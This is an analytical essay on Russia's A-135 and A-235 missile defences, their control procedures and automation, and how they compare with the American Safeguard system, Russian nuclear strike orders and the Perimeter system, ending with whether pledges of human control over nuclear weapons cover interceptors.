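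The risk of a mistaken shot also grows with the time the system spends enabled. GlobalSecurity.org lists seven false missile warnings between 1978 and 2015, about one every five years, and the list is probably incomplete. At that rate, the chance of a false warning during a month-long enabling order would be about 1.5 per cent. Most of these warnings would give the Don-2N radar nothing to track, so the system would have no target. But an off-course test missile, or a large piece of debris falling towards Moscow, would be a real object that the radar could follow. If the rules required no further approval, only the computer's criteria for recognising a warhead could then prevent a launch.

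## The A-235 successor: warheads, launchers and control

Russia could remove the worst result of a mistaken launch by replacing the A-135's nuclear interceptors with missiles that destroy a warhead by colliding with it. Several press accounts say the A-235, Moscow's planned next missile defence, already uses such missiles, and some say it has been on duty since 2019. These claims are hard to check, partly because writers use the name "A-235" for different projects.

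### One name for several projects

Soviet engineers began work on the A-235 in 1975, while they were still designing the A-135. Under a 1978 plan, it would defend Moscow and the surrounding industrial region. On 15 July 1985, the Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers ordered further work. According to that year's planning memo, the goal was to intercept 8 to 12 complex ballistic targets and up to 40 Pershing II-type missiles. Tests were due in 1995.

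Nearly all the planned improvement was against warheads with decoys. The planners already expected the A-135 to stop 35 Pershing IIs, so the successor's goal of 40 was only a small increase. But the goal for complex targets rose from one or two to as many as 12, even though the ABM Treaty still limited Moscow to 100 interceptors. The designers must have counted on a better radar and better computers to reduce the number of interceptors fired at decoys.

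The programme survived the Soviet collapse under the code name Samolyot-M ("Aircraft-M"). In *Aerostat*, a 2021 article based largely on Russian procurement records, Hendrickx writes that this work began in 1991 and progressed very slowly. Podvig describes Samolyot-M as a moderate upgrade of the A-135, mainly of its Don-2N radar.

| Project | What it is | Link to the A-235 |
|---|---|---|
| Samolyot-M | Upgrade of the A-135's main parts | Code name of the programme itself |
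| PRS-1M, or 53T6M | Improved version of the short-range 53T6 | Probably the short-range interceptor |
| Nudol | Missile on a truck, tested since 2014 | Disputed |
| Svyatogor | Complex with a near twin of Nudol's missile | Possibly a fixed part of the system |
| Aerostat | Long-range missile, probably derived from an intercontinental one | Probably the long-range interceptor |

The PRS-1M that Russia tested in 2017 had essentially the same launch container as the old 53T6, which suggests a modest upgrade. DFRLab called it the newest addition to the A-135. It can also be part of the A-235, since the army could put the new missiles into the old silos a few at a time.

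Most of the confusion comes from Nudol, which many websites treat as another name for the whole A-235. Hendrickx finds "no convincing documentary evidence" that Nudol will even be part of the system. Its missile is numbered 14A042. Russia typically gives 14A numbers to space launch vehicles, whereas the A-135's interceptors have T6 in their names. Two official safety documents also describe the missile as a rocket for space-related purposes.

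There is also some evidence for a connection. The project takes its name from a place north-west of Moscow where the A-35 once had launchers. Podvig adds that the upgrade of the Dunay-3U radar at Chekhov, part of the A-135's original equipment, was directly linked to Nudol. He also cites a Soviet precedent called Amulet, a plan to add a conventionally armed anti-satellite interceptor to the A-135.

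Leaked factory documents suggest how both sides could be partly right. *Project Nudol*, an investigation by the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch, reports that the Novator design bureau is developing two similar missiles that share many components. One is Nudol's 14A042, and the other is the 102A6, part of the 103T6 complex, which is apparently named Svyatogor. Papers from a propellant plant in Perm describe Nudol as a mobile anti-satellite complex and Svyatogor as a "multifunctional missile complex" or an air defence system. StateWatch suggests that Svyatogor could become a fixed layer of the A-235, while Nudol serves separately against satellites.

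Hendrickx found "Product 103T6" in a radar company's annual report but could not tell whether it was another missile or a misprint for Aerostat's 106T6. The leaked documents also mention 103T6, so if they are genuine, it was not a misprint. The match makes them a little more credible, although a forger could have taken the designation from Hendrickx's article.

### Aerostat, the long-range project

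Hendrickx's account of Aerostat draws on contracts, court papers, company reports and technical articles. A court document shows that the Defence Ministry hired Almaz-Antey, Russia's main air defence company, on 12 July 2013 to develop a "long-range intercept complex" for the country's missile defence. The main subcontractor is the Moscow Institute of Thermal Technology, which builds intercontinental missiles and had not worked on missile defence before.

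The missile's design is less certain. In 2017 Pavel Sozinov, a deputy head of Almaz-Antey, published an article on simulating an advanced long-range interceptor to be used against complex ballistic targets and satellites. He did not name the project. A researcher at the company that probably makes Aerostat's guidance system then repeated part of the description almost word for word. Another paper from that company uses a term for the upper stage that appears almost exclusively in the Moscow institute's publications. Hendrickx infers from these clues that the missile may use the first two stages of an existing intercontinental missile, with a third stage that steers a homing device into the target. He acknowledges that Sozinov may have been writing about Nudol rather than Aerostat.

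The contract called for a "live experiment" in October 2017 and readiness for production in November 2021. The experiment took place late, on 26 December 2017, and the ministry sued Almaz-Antey over this and other delays, including late software. The court ended the contract at the ministry's request. By then the ministry had signed another contract, but the known work under it is labelled research, the stage before development. Aerostat therefore seems to have gone back a stage, and Hendrickx thought in 2021 that it could still be a long way from service.

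### The Nudol launches

Outsiders learn of Nudol launches from American officials and from Russian notices that close the airspace where parts of the rocket will fall. A notice alone does not prove a launch. Russia closed the usual areas in May and June 2021, apparently without firing anything.

Secure World Foundation's *Russian Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) lists eleven known or suspected tests. Ten were at Plesetsk in northern Russia, and the fact sheet gives the location of the other, in December 2016, only as "Central Russia". The heights it lists are estimates.

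| Date | Height reached | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | 1 km | Failed shortly after launch |
| 22 April 2015 | 0 km | Failed at launch |
| 18 November 2015 | 100 km | First successful flight, probably of the rocket alone |
| 25 May 2016 | 10 km | Rocket test |
| 16 December 2016 | 100 km | Rocket test |
| 26 March 2018 | 100 km | First launch from the truck |
| 23 December 2018 | 500 km | Possible interception test |
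| 15 November 2019 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 15 April 2020 | 500 km | Possible interception test |
| 16 December 2020 | 500 km | Possible interception test |
| 15 November 2021 | 470 km | Destroyed a satellite |

According to Hendrickx, none of the launches before 2021 seems to have involved a target. In the last launch, in 2021, the missile's homing device hit Cosmos 1408, a dead Soviet satellite, and the collision produced more than 1,800 trackable pieces of debris. The crew of the International Space Station had to shelter in their return spacecraft.

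The last well-supported Nudol launch is the one that destroyed the satellite in November 2021. UNIAN, retelling an analysis by Defense Express, puts the last known launch in 2024 but gives neither an exact date nor a source. Secure World Foundation's fact sheet from December 2024 does not include it, and the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, current as of July 2026, mentions only the 2021 launch. The main updates listed for Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* also include no new Russian test of this kind.

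The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia's ASAT Test* gives a different count of eleven, crediting the A-235 with at least that many tests between 2017 and 2021, based on Defence Ministry announcements. Only six of the Nudol launches in the table fall in those years, so most of the other tests it counts must be something else, probably interceptor launches at Sary Shagan. Shaikh attributes one such launch, in November 2020, to the A-135. Analysts can apparently credit the same missile to either system, which makes the A-235 look better tested than it is.

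### Whether the A-235 is on duty

The claim that the A-235 has been on duty since 2019 can't be traced to a named source. The fullest version is in Military Watch Magazine's *Самая дальнобойная в мире* ("The longest-range in the world"), which the Russian site InoSMI published in translation in June 2026. It states that the system took up combat duty after successful tests from a mobile launcher in 2018, but it cites no official or document. The Soha article with the same date follows it almost paragraph by paragraph. Another Soha article, *A - 235 Nudol*, credits "Russian military sources" without naming any. InoSMI was only translating a foreign magazine, so the claim's appearance there is not Russian confirmation.

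The 2019 date may have begun as a forecast. In February 2018 Russian newspapers expected the new system to be in place around Moscow by the end of the year, and Nudol flew from its truck for the first time that March. A writer who assumed the deployment had gone to plan would have dated it to 2019.

There is better evidence that Nudol, at least, was not ready then. Hendrickx cites an anonymous source in the Russian defence industry who said in June 2020 that unresolved technical problems would keep it off combat duty until 2021 at the earliest. Secure World Foundation still judged in December 2024 that Russia's missiles of this type were not operational. The Space Review's *The successful development of Russia's counterspace activities in LEO and GEO*, from 2026, calls Nudol "likely" operational, but only on the basis of its successful testing. The U.S. Space Force writes that China's anti-satellite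 missile became operational and that Russia has deployed laser weapons, but does not say either of Nudol. This is mild evidence that American intelligence has not seen it deployed.

UNIAN reported in June 2026 that Russia had not officially announced accepting the complete A-235 system into service. Kristensen and colleagues had also found no sign of it in service, and nothing appears to have changed by early December 2026.

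A weaker version of the claim could still be true. Military Watch also writes that the A-235 replaced "elements" of the A-135. Russia has certainly modernised the Don-2N, and it may have put some PRS-1M missiles into the silos unannounced. If the A-235 is mainly an upgrade, it could enter service piece by piece, with no single start date. But that would not be the new mobile system with conventional interceptors that the articles describe.

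### Hitting a warhead without a nuclear explosion

A direct hit on a warhead half a metre across allows an error of roughly half a metre. The A-135 steers its interceptors by radio from the ground, which can't achieve that accuracy. Even the modernised Don-2N's best published error in elevation, 0.02 degrees, amounts to about 100 metres at 300 kilometres. So for a direct hit, the interceptor has to find the target with its own sensor and correct its course.

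Nudol appears to have such a sensor, which Hendrickx identifies as an electro-optical homing head that works in visible light and the mid-infrared. Procurement records suggest that Aerostat has the same device or a very similar one, with a laser to measure distance.

A rough calculation shows how accurate the sensor and how powerful the thrusters must be. From 10 kilometres away, half a metre spans an angle of about 0.003 degrees, a seventh of the radar's best error. A telescope 20 centimetres wide could in principle resolve this at mid-infrared wavelengths. Suppose the interceptor and warhead approach each other at 10 kilometres a second, and the interceptor would miss by 100 metres on radar guidance alone. If it detects the warhead at 50 kilometres, it has five seconds to correct its course and must accelerate sideways at 8 metres per second squared, slightly less than gravity. If it detects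 the warhead at 20 kilometres, it has two seconds and needs more than six times the acceleration. Cold or partly hidden warheads would be detected later, so they would be much harder to hit even with an accurate sensor.

In 2017 Podvig was not aware of any Russian work on a device to destroy targets by collision, though he thought an anti-satellite missile would almost certainly be non-nuclear. The destruction of Cosmos 1408 has since shown that Russia can destroy a satellite without a nuclear warhead. It does not show that Russia could intercept an incoming warhead the same way, because the satellite was much larger, followed a known orbit and had no decoys around it.

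Podvig's other doubts still apply. Russia has no radars far forward, which he considers essential for intercepting missiles in mid-flight. He also could not rule out a nuclear interceptor for the new system, because Russian experts were so sceptical of a non-nuclear one. A homing device would have to tell the warhead from the decoys in space, where there is no air drag to separate them. Its infrared sensor might help, because a thin balloon and a heavy warhead warm and cool at different rates, but decoy designers can try to imitate the warhead's temperature changes.

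The short-range PRS-1M is the part of the A-235 most likely to still carry nuclear warheads. It is an upgrade of a missile that is steered by radio commands, and there is no good evidence that it has a homing head. Accounts of its armament differ, and some allow for either nuclear or conventional warheads. The A-235 could therefore use conventional interceptors for the first attempt in space and nuclear ones for whatever gets through. Military Watch presents collision with the target as the system's distinguishing feature, but also writes that its interceptors can explode near the target.

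### What would change if it worked

With a fully conventional system, a computer that misclassified debris as a warhead could no longer set off a nuclear explosion near Moscow. There would be no nuclear burst from an interceptor for the leaders to mistake for an enemy strike, and no electromagnetic pulse to cut the telephone lines.

Conventional warheads would also remove some of the chances people have to prevent a shot. A conventional interceptor doesn't need a warhead brought by convoy from a nuclear depot, or a nuclear release. It could stand armed all year, leaving the enabling order as the main human check before the computer takes over. That order would be easier to give and to leave in force.

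The formula for weighing a miss against a mistaken shot gives the same result. In the earlier example of a single missile, firing made sense only if the probability of a real attack exceeded 17 per cent, mainly because a mistaken nuclear burst might start a war. If a mistaken shot with a conventional interceptor killed nobody directly, and the expected deaths from an accidental war fell from 100,000 to 1,000, the required probability would drop to 0.2 per cent. A conventional A-235 could therefore reasonably fire on far weaker evidence than the A-135, and its designers would have less reason to make it wait for human approval.

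Some risk of war would remain. If Aerostat does use the stages of an intercontinental missile, its launch could look like the start of a nuclear attack to countries watching by satellite, at least until they had tracked it for a while. An interceptor that hit a foreign satellite by mistake would also cause a crisis.

Time would still be short with a long-range interceptor, because intercepting a warhead farther from Moscow leaves less time for a decision. Suppose a radar starts tracking a warhead 2,000 kilometres from the city. The warhead moves at 7 kilometres a second, and the interceptor averages 4. If they meet 300 kilometres out, the warhead takes 243 seconds to get there and the interceptor 75, which leaves 168 seconds for a decision. If they meet 600 kilometres out, only 50 seconds remain. Each extra kilometre shortens the decision time by about 0.4 seconds, because the warhead reaches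 the meeting point sooner and the interceptor takes longer to get there.

Even 50 seconds is longer than the ten or so available with the 53T6 once the atmosphere has separated the decoys from the warheads. An officer might have time to approve a plan for defending against the whole attack, but would have to do so before anyone knew which objects were decoys. If the first interceptor missed, the warhead would be less than 90 seconds from the city, and the computer would have to manage any second attempt.

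### What is known about control

The documents on the A-235 describe its equipment but not who may order it to fire. The Don-2N already has its new computers, and Podvig dates the completion of the radar's modernisation to about 2007. Nudol has its own command system, the 14P078, and a fixed radar, the 14Ts031 at Chekhov. That radar is a rebuilt Dunay-3U. According to a manufacturer's brochure that Hendrickx cites, its main job is to catalogue objects in space. A court document he found mentions communications equipment to connect Nudol with the headquarters of the space surveillance network.

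That connection fits an anti-satellite weapon, which can work much more slowly than a missile defence. The orbit of Cosmos 1408 was public, and Russia announced the airspace closure two days before the shot. Officers had ample time to discuss the launch, so we can infer little from the test about how the same missile would be controlled during a nuclear attack.

The Defence Ministry also gave Almaz-Antey a project called Selektsiya on the day it ordered Aerostat. Hendrickx thinks its aim is a single command structure for Russia's air and missile defences, but it is unclear whether the project is related to the A-235. A single structure could pass a general's order to every unit faster, but it could equally pass targets from one computer to another without human involvement.

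Military Watch describes the A-235 as networked with Russia's warning satellites and long-range radars. The article gives no details, but the claim is plausible because Colonel Cheburin said the existing system is also linked to early warning. Podvig wrote in 2017 that Russia had no working constellation of warning satellites, and that outsiders did not know how far its newer warning radars could be integrated into a missile defence. The satellite gap has since narrowed, as the U.S. Space Force now lists missile warning among the tasks of Russian satellites.

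Mobile launchers would be harder to keep connected to the radar than the A-135's silos. The silos have a permanent data network, whereas a truck has to use radio or plug in at a prepared site. If it loses the connection, its crew can't receive a target, so they could hardly fire usefully on their own even if the rules allowed it. People would have a physical part in the launch, because the crew have to drive the truck and prepare the missile, but they could finish this work hours before an attack.

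A homing interceptor is also more autonomous than a 53T6, which ground computers steer almost to the end of its flight. It must calculate its final course corrections on board, using its own sensor. If the sensor detects several objects, the interceptor may have to pick one by itself a few seconds before impact, too late for a person to take part in the choice.

Soha's claim that the A-235's data processing must be fully automated adds little to this. It seems to come from the Military Watch article, whose Russian translation has only "automated". The Vietnamese writer may have added "fully", or the Russian translator may have dropped it from the English original. Either way, the phrase refers to handling radar data, and neither article identifies who or what decides to fire.

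Nobody appears to have published a sourced report that the A-235 uses artificial intelligence. Hendrickx's survey of contracts, patents and technical papers describes a good deal of computer modelling, but engineers use these simulations of radars, rockets and orbits to design the system and estimate its performance.

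## Comparison with American interceptors and with Russia's own strike forces

The A-135's automatic mode has three possible explanations. Russia may be willing to automate nuclear weapons in general. It may accept automation only in a defence that has seconds to act. Or any state that built such a defence might have automated it to about the same degree. The United States once had a very similar system and published far more about it, so the American system helps to test the third explanation. Russia's rules for nuclear strikes help to test the first two.

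### Safeguard, the American counterpart

Safeguard was an American missile defence with nuclear-armed interceptors. The Nixon administration began it in March 1969 and planned up to twelve sites. After the ABM Treaty was signed and Congress refused to pay for a site at Washington, only one complex remained, in North Dakota, where it protected Minuteman intercontinental missile silos. Its command centre was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The short-range interceptors began arriving in North Dakota in June 1974, according to *Chapter 9. Sprint Missile Subsystem*. The Army withdrew the system in February 1976.

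Safeguard was arranged much like the A-135. A long-range interceptor called Spartan would meet warheads in space, and a short-range one called Sprint would attack any that got through in the atmosphere, at heights of up to about 30 kilometres. Spartan had a 4-megaton warhead and Sprint a 2-kiloton one, according to Minutes of the National Security Council (1969). A four-faced ground radar guided both missiles, and its computer, like the Elbrus-2, had up to ten processors. According to *Status of the Development of the Antiballistic Missile Systems*, Sprint accelerated so fast that the defenders could wait for incoming objects to re-enter the atmosphere before firing it. By then the air would have separated the decoys from the warheads. Safeguard's officers would therefore have had about as little time for the last interceptions as the A-135's crew.

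Soviet engineers could read a good deal about the American work and may have borrowed from it, so the two countries may not have reached the same design independently. But the shortage of time came from physics and would have existed whether or not the Soviet engineers copied the design.

Bell Laboratories (1975), which developed Safeguard, wrote a history of the project for the Army. According to its *Chapter 11. Data Processing System*, Safeguard's computers identified and tracked the threat, assigned interceptors, worked out where to intercept and generated the orders to launch and guide the missiles. They had to send the radar new commands every few milliseconds.

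According to *Chapter 4. Safeguard System*, the designers automated combat functions wherever this was feasible and worth the cost, so that man was "a controller rather than an operator". Officers could intervene in many ways, but the sequence required their action only once, at a step called "system release". After that, the computers would go on assigning and launching interceptors unless the officers intervened.

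Safeguard therefore ran the battle automatically, but only after a human gave the order to begin. The general who spoke to Weitz in 2011 described the A-135 in the same way, although people who read the Russian interviews sometimes think that automatic operation and the need for a human order contradict each other.

### How American officers released the missiles

The president had to authorise the use of nuclear weapons first. The rest of the procedure, as *Chapter 12. Ballistic Missile Defense Center* and the chapter on data processing describe it, used two separate sets of equipment:

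1. In the air defence command's operations centre, officers sent a coded message called the Nuclear Employment Authority. Equipment in North Dakota decoded it, displayed it to the crew and passed it to the combat software.
2. In Safeguard's own command centre, in the same mountain, officers sent a second coded message that enabled launches. It operated an electromechanical switch in each missile's underground cell. Until the switch closed, it interrupted the circuits that charged and triggered the missile's firing unit, and one of the launch signals as well.

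Each set of equipment had two controllers, which suggests that two people had to act together, though one controller may have been a spare. Officers could also withdraw the authority or send a message that returned the switches to safe.

It is unclear whether the A-135's enabling order and nuclear release are one act or two. Safeguard separated the two. Its software had to register that it had authority, and a physical switch separately blocked launch, so a software fault alone could not have fired a missile whose switch was still open.

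The commander in Colorado could also hold the fire of all the Spartans or block nuclear enabling. He could order the system to hold fire on a single target, stop engaging it or force an interception. Another officer, the tactical director, could control the launch and even the "burst" of individual missiles, which suggests that he could keep a warhead from exploding after launch. Published descriptions of the A-135 do not make clear whether its crew can do this.

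These controls would probably have been of limited use against Sprint's targets. An officer could have stopped all firing with one action, but he would hardly have had time to review a list of targets in the seconds after re-entry. Spartan would have given him more time because it met its targets far away, but the objects he was judging might have been decoys. In the usual terms, the officers were "on the loop" for Spartan and nearly "out of the loop" for Sprint.

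The designers divided orders from higher command into "directives", which an officer in North Dakota had to carry out by hand, and "controls", which took effect there automatically. Using controls, a general in Colorado could change what the system did without anyone at the missile site agreeing.

The time limit did affect the release procedure. Earlier Army systems had relied on the responsible officers being close to the weapon. Safeguard's officers were in another state, and the time allowed for release had to be shorter than for any system the Nuclear Weapon System Safety Committee had reviewed before. The engineers responded by making the human order travel faster. The data link from the command centre carried 4,800 bits a second, so a 1,000-bit coded message would have arrived in about a fifth of a second.

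Nearly all the delay would have come from reaching the president and getting a decision. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defence, told the National Security Council that the long-range radar could detect targets 1,500 to 2,000 miles away. At 7 kilometres a second, a warhead covers that distance in roughly six to eight minutes. Other sensors might have added some warning, but the procedure depended on finding and briefing the president very quickly.

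The designers also guarded against confusing an exercise with a battle. During exercises, one part of the computer simulated an attack while the other part responded using its normal combat programs, and a separate unit cut every command path to the missile launch stations. In the Soviet incident of 1978, by contrast, a radar station's simulated attack reached the General Staff as a real warning. No published description of the A-135 mentions an equivalent cut-off, but it may well have one, since its crews hold about two training sessions a day.

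### Where the American record is fuller, and where it stops

The names of the controls on a Safeguard commander's console are public, but nobody outside Russia can learn the same about the A-135. Technical papers on Safeguard's software are also public. The introduction to those papers, *SAFEGUARD Data-Processing System*, states that secrecy kept out only a few innovations and that most of the important problems involved no security questions. Congress also discussed the system openly, and a Senate subcommittee's six days of hearings in March 1969 were published as the U.S. Senate's *Strategic and foreign policy implications of ABM systems* (1969). The Soviet Union had no such public debate about the A-135.

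The American record contains much less about when a president would have given the release. He could have waited for an attack, or given it in a crisis and left it in force. There are precedents for the second option. Declassified files show President Eisenhower gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in an emergency, mainly in case a first strike cut their communications with the president. The files suggest that Kennedy and Johnson continued his instructions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*.

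Another American plan went further. Until President Johnson approved changes in October 1968, standing instructions provided for an automatic full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if an attack left the president dead or out of reach, even if the attackers had used only conventional weapons. "Automatic" meant that officers would carry out an order already given, not that a machine would decide. These plans show that American leaders were prepared to give advance authority over weapons that could do far more harm than Sprint, but they don't show that a president gave such authority to Safeguard's officers.

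When the National Security Council discussed the system on 5 March 1969, the participants talked about cost, China, the Soviet build-up and the effect on arms talks. According to the minutes, nobody asked who would be allowed to fire. This suggests that senior officials did not regard automatic operation as the controversial part of the plan, although the minutes are brief and may leave things out.

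According to *The Politics of ABM*, some opponents of Safeguard were willing to consider launch on warning instead, a policy of firing all the American missiles before a suspected attack could destroy them. This would have put leaders under more pressure. Under that policy a false alarm could have started a nuclear war, whereas one that triggered Safeguard would have caused nuclear explosions over or near North America. An automated defence can therefore reduce the need to retaliate quickly, if leaders trust it enough to wait.

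The Americans also advertised automation. In *How do you stop an ICBM?*, Bell Telephone Laboratories (1961) called Nike Zeus, a predecessor of Safeguard, "a fully automated system". A reader of the advertisement alone might have concluded that no human order would come before the first launch. Nike Zeus never entered service, and its release rules may have differed from Safeguard's, but the later history shows how easily a company promoting its computers can fail to mention the order a general must give. Colonel Cheburin may have left out the same step when he spoke about "the whole system".

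Safeguard's designers left individual launches to the computer even though they were defending missile silos, not a city. Packard pointed out that a defence of silos does not have to save 90 per cent of them, whereas protecting only 20 per cent of a population would be no use. Safeguard could therefore have let some warheads through while an officer hesitated. The A-135's designers had to protect a capital, so they had a stronger reason to avoid delay, but a burst over Moscow would also have endangered far more people than one over the plains of North Dakota.

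The United States seems to have kept warheads mounted on its interceptors, while Russia probably stores the A-135's warheads separately. The history describes the American interceptors as nuclear-armed and ready for launch in their cells, and the U.S. Army's *Marshall signs Safeguard operations plan* gives Safeguard's commander responsibility for the safety of the nuclear weapons on site and their circuits. The Americans may have been comfortable with mounted warheads because the switch in each cell let them keep the missiles safe without moving anything.

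### Orders for a Russian nuclear strike

A Russian nuclear strike would begin with the same warning network as an A-135 engagement, but people have a larger role in what follows. According to Ryabikhin, satellites can detect a launch about a minute before the radars do. The network's computers give the warning a threat level and raise that level automatically. An operator reports on a separate channel that an automatic warning has gone out, and can argue that it should go no further because it is mistaken or unimportant. If the operator doesn't object, the warning continues upwards.

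At least two of the three holders of nuclear briefcases must then send the codes that permit a strike. The briefcases, called Cheget, are terminals of the Kazbek command network. Kazbek is automated in the Russian sense, meaning that it transmits the order but people decide whether to give it.

The order goes to the central command post of the Strategic Rocket Forces, in a bunker 30 metres below ground at Vlasikha, near Moscow. Four shifts take turns there, in constant contact with missile units where almost 6,000 officers are on duty. Ryabikhin describes a newer version of the command network that can send combat orders directly to the launchers, which may soon leave some of these officers with less to do. Local crews would also have less chance to catch a mistake like the false alert order of the mid-1970s.

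Leaders have much longer to order a retaliatory strike than a missile defence has to intercept a warhead. If an intercontinental missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, leaders who want to retaliate before it lands have perhaps 15 or 20 minutes after the first confirmed warning, and less if the missile comes from a nearby submarine. That is very little time to decide on a nuclear war, but it is enough for them to consult by telephone. Planners have also chosen the targets in advance, so a strike doesn't require anyone to sort warheads from decoys in the last ten seconds, as an interception does. Russia therefore has a much weaker physical reason to let a computer order a strike than to let one fire an interceptor.

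### Perimeter and the people in it

The exception may be Perimeter, which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand". It is a system for passing launch orders to Russia's nuclear forces if an attack has destroyed the leadership. Ryabikhin, citing the Defence Ministry's website, says it was introduced in 1986. General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, confirmed in 2011 that it was still on duty.

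Perimeter launches command missiles that fly over the country and use radio transmitters to broadcast the order to fire to the surviving silos and submarines. Ryabikhin also repeats unconfirmed reports that artificial intelligence software monitors many signs of an attack through the system's own sensors. He warns that most of what people think they know about Perimeter comes from rumours, mainly in the Western media. The claim about artificial intelligence is hard to believe of the original system because it dates from the 1980s, and the term may loosely refer to a set of fixed rules.

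Former insiders disagree on whether a person makes the final decision to launch. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on the system, said that Soviet leaders would switch it on in a crisis. It would then check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and test whether it could still reach the General Staff. If it detected explosions and could not reach the General Staff, the power to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a protected bunker, who would have to decide whether to use it. Viktor Korobushin, a former general of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told an American interviewer in the early 1990s that sensors detecting light, radiation and pressure could trigger the command missiles without the agreement of anyone in a bunker, even if all the leaders were dead.

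Yarynich's account is more detailed and gives the duty officers a clear purpose. Korobushin may have left the officers out, as the colonels did when they spoke about the A-135 on the radio. Or the two men may have been describing different stages of the design. Ryabikhin's statement that a strike could go ahead even if the crews at missile units were dead does not show which account is right, because those crews carry out orders and would not judge whether the country was under attack.

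Both accounts agree that Perimeter is meant for a crisis and that leaders must first give an enabling order, which could stay in force for days. Once enabled, Perimeter waits until nuclear weapons have exploded, so a false radar track could not set it off by itself. The A-135 has to fire before the warhead lands, so it must rely on its radar.

The two systems could also interact badly. A volley of A-135 interceptors over Moscow could produce both conditions Yarynich describes, nuclear explosions and broken communications. High-altitude bursts would barely shake the ground, so sensors that measure tremors or pressure should be able to distinguish them from a strike on the city. If the sensors failed to do so, officers in the bunker would have to realise what had happened, assuming the bunker is staffed.

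The table compares the four procedures at the five points where a person could act. The entries for Perimeter follow Yarynich unless otherwise noted.

| Point | Safeguard | A-135 | Russian strike by normal order | Perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the warhead | Apparently done in advance | Probably left until a crisis | Done in advance on many missiles | As for a normal strike |
| Enabling order | President, then officers with coded messages | General Staff, according to one general | President and at least one other briefcase holder | Leaders, in a crisis |
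| Choosing targets | Computer, though officers could intervene | Computer | Planners, in advance | Planners, in advance |
| Approving each shot | Not required | Probably not required | One decision covers the strike | Duty officers decide on the whole strike; nobody does, in Korobushin's version |
| Stopping a shot | Officers could hold fire or stop an engagement | Unknown | Possible before launch | Duty officers can refuse to launch |

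### Russian views on leaving decisions to machines

Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Rogozin, who oversaw the defence industry, warned students and scientists in Tomsk in October 2016 that "man might give up the right to strike back to a machine". He said this worried him more than the possibility of Russia giving in to NATO. According to The Moscow Times' *Russian Deputy Prime Minister Rogozin Fears Robot-Launched Nuclear Strike* (2016), he thought Russia was then secure from a nuclear attack but expected hypersonic warheads to change this soon.

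Rogozin evidently believed that people still held the right to strike back. If he knew how Perimeter worked, as someone in his post probably did, his remark mildly supports Yarynich's version. But he was a politician who liked dramatic statements, and in the same week he announced that androids would pilot a new Russian spacecraft.

Rogozin, like Cheburin nine months earlier, reasoned that some weapons leave people too little time to respond. Cheburin presented this as a reason to be proud of an automatic defence, while Rogozin saw it as a reason to fear automatic retaliation. Rogozin did not mention interceptors, and the two views are compatible if Russian officials regard shooting down a warhead as different from launching a strike.

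Ryabikhin, a former Soviet air force officer who became an arms control researcher, makes a more careful argument about warning systems. He accepts much of the chief designers' case for trusting their algorithm over an operator. He attributes past malfunctions partly to mistakes by personnel, but also to natural phenomena that the programmers had not understood and to poor knowledge of how other countries use their missiles. He writes that the sun's behaviour caused problems for the algorithm for some time. In his view, programmers cannot foresee every emergency or provocation and write it into a program.

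He concludes that an operator rarely needs to make a decision, but that the process can't work without people. In this view, the operator doesn't approve every step. The machine handles the ordinary cases, and the operator handles those its designers didn't foresee. He would leave room for human judgement even if the system registered a launch and the warhead exploded on Russian territory. A massive retaliatory strike would still not be justified, he argues, because the launch could have been an accident or the work of terrorists.

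Ryabikhin's argument is harder to apply to an interceptor. An operator who suspects that the sun has confused a sensor can wait for a second sensor to confirm or contradict it, and a strike force loses little by waiting. The crew of the A-135 can wait only until the warhead is too low to hit. People could therefore exercise the kind of judgement Ryabikhin describes when the enabling order is given, minutes earlier, but scarcely at the moment of firing.

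### Which explanation fits best

Some evidence supports the idea that Russia tolerates automation throughout its nuclear forces. Designers removed an operator from part of the warning network, threat levels rise automatically, and orders may soon go straight to the launchers. But in each case the machine passes on information or an order, and the decision to strike still requires at least two senior people. The main evidence of a machine making that decision is Korobushin's description of Perimeter, which a more detailed account contradicts.

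Time pressure explains more, because it accounts for the difference between the A-135, where the computer apparently fires without consent for each shot, and the strike forces, where leaders have minutes and keep the decision. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Perimeter has little to do with speed. Its designers feared that nobody would be left to give an order. The same fear could have affected the A-135, and if Soviet leaders dealt with it the same way, they may have planned to enable the system early in a crisis and leave it enabled.

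Safeguard is the best evidence that another state would have done much the same. Its American designers faced the same physics with similar missiles, and they also let a computer sort targets, assign interceptors and launch them after one human release. Automatic firing is hard to explain as peculiarly Russian, since a democracy with an open debate adopted it too.

Two systems are a small sample, and both belonged to superpowers in the same arms race. States that could not accept computer-controlled nuclear launches would presumably never have built such a defence, so they do not appear in the comparison. American designers may have felt as much need for automation as Soviet ones, but the United States gave up Safeguard within two years of receiving its first Sprints, while Moscow's system is still on duty after three decades.

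The similarity also covers only part of the firing process. Physical constraints pushed both countries towards letting a computer choose the targets and fire at the right second. Each country could still choose how early a leader could enable the system, whether each missile had a separate safety switch and whether an officer could cancel a shot. American records show what the United States chose on the last two points. All three remain open for the A-135, and Russia's choices could have made its firing either much more cautious than Safeguard's or much less.

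### Whether pledges of human control cover interceptors

In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged in a working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty to maintain "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

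Concern about artificial intelligence prompted both statements, but neither limits its promise of human control to AI. A computer following rules from the 1980s can replace human decision-making just as a newer one can, so the age of the A-135's programs would not exempt the system.

Whether firing an interceptor counts as using a nuclear weapon is a more difficult question. It does in the ordinary meaning of the words, since a nuclear warhead explodes in a war. But diplomats who discuss nuclear use normally mean strikes on an enemy, and an interceptor explodes over the defender's own territory or in space. American practice supports the ordinary meaning. Safeguard's officers had to receive a message called the Nuclear Employment Authority before they could fire, so "employment", the word in the 2022 pledge, already covered interceptors in the 1970s.

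If the pledges do apply, they would constrain an A-135 to different degrees. The American-Chinese wording concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons. A general who enables the system after an attack has begun makes that decision, and the computer then carries it out. A standing order given a month earlier would be much harder to defend, although a government could argue that a human had decided in advance.

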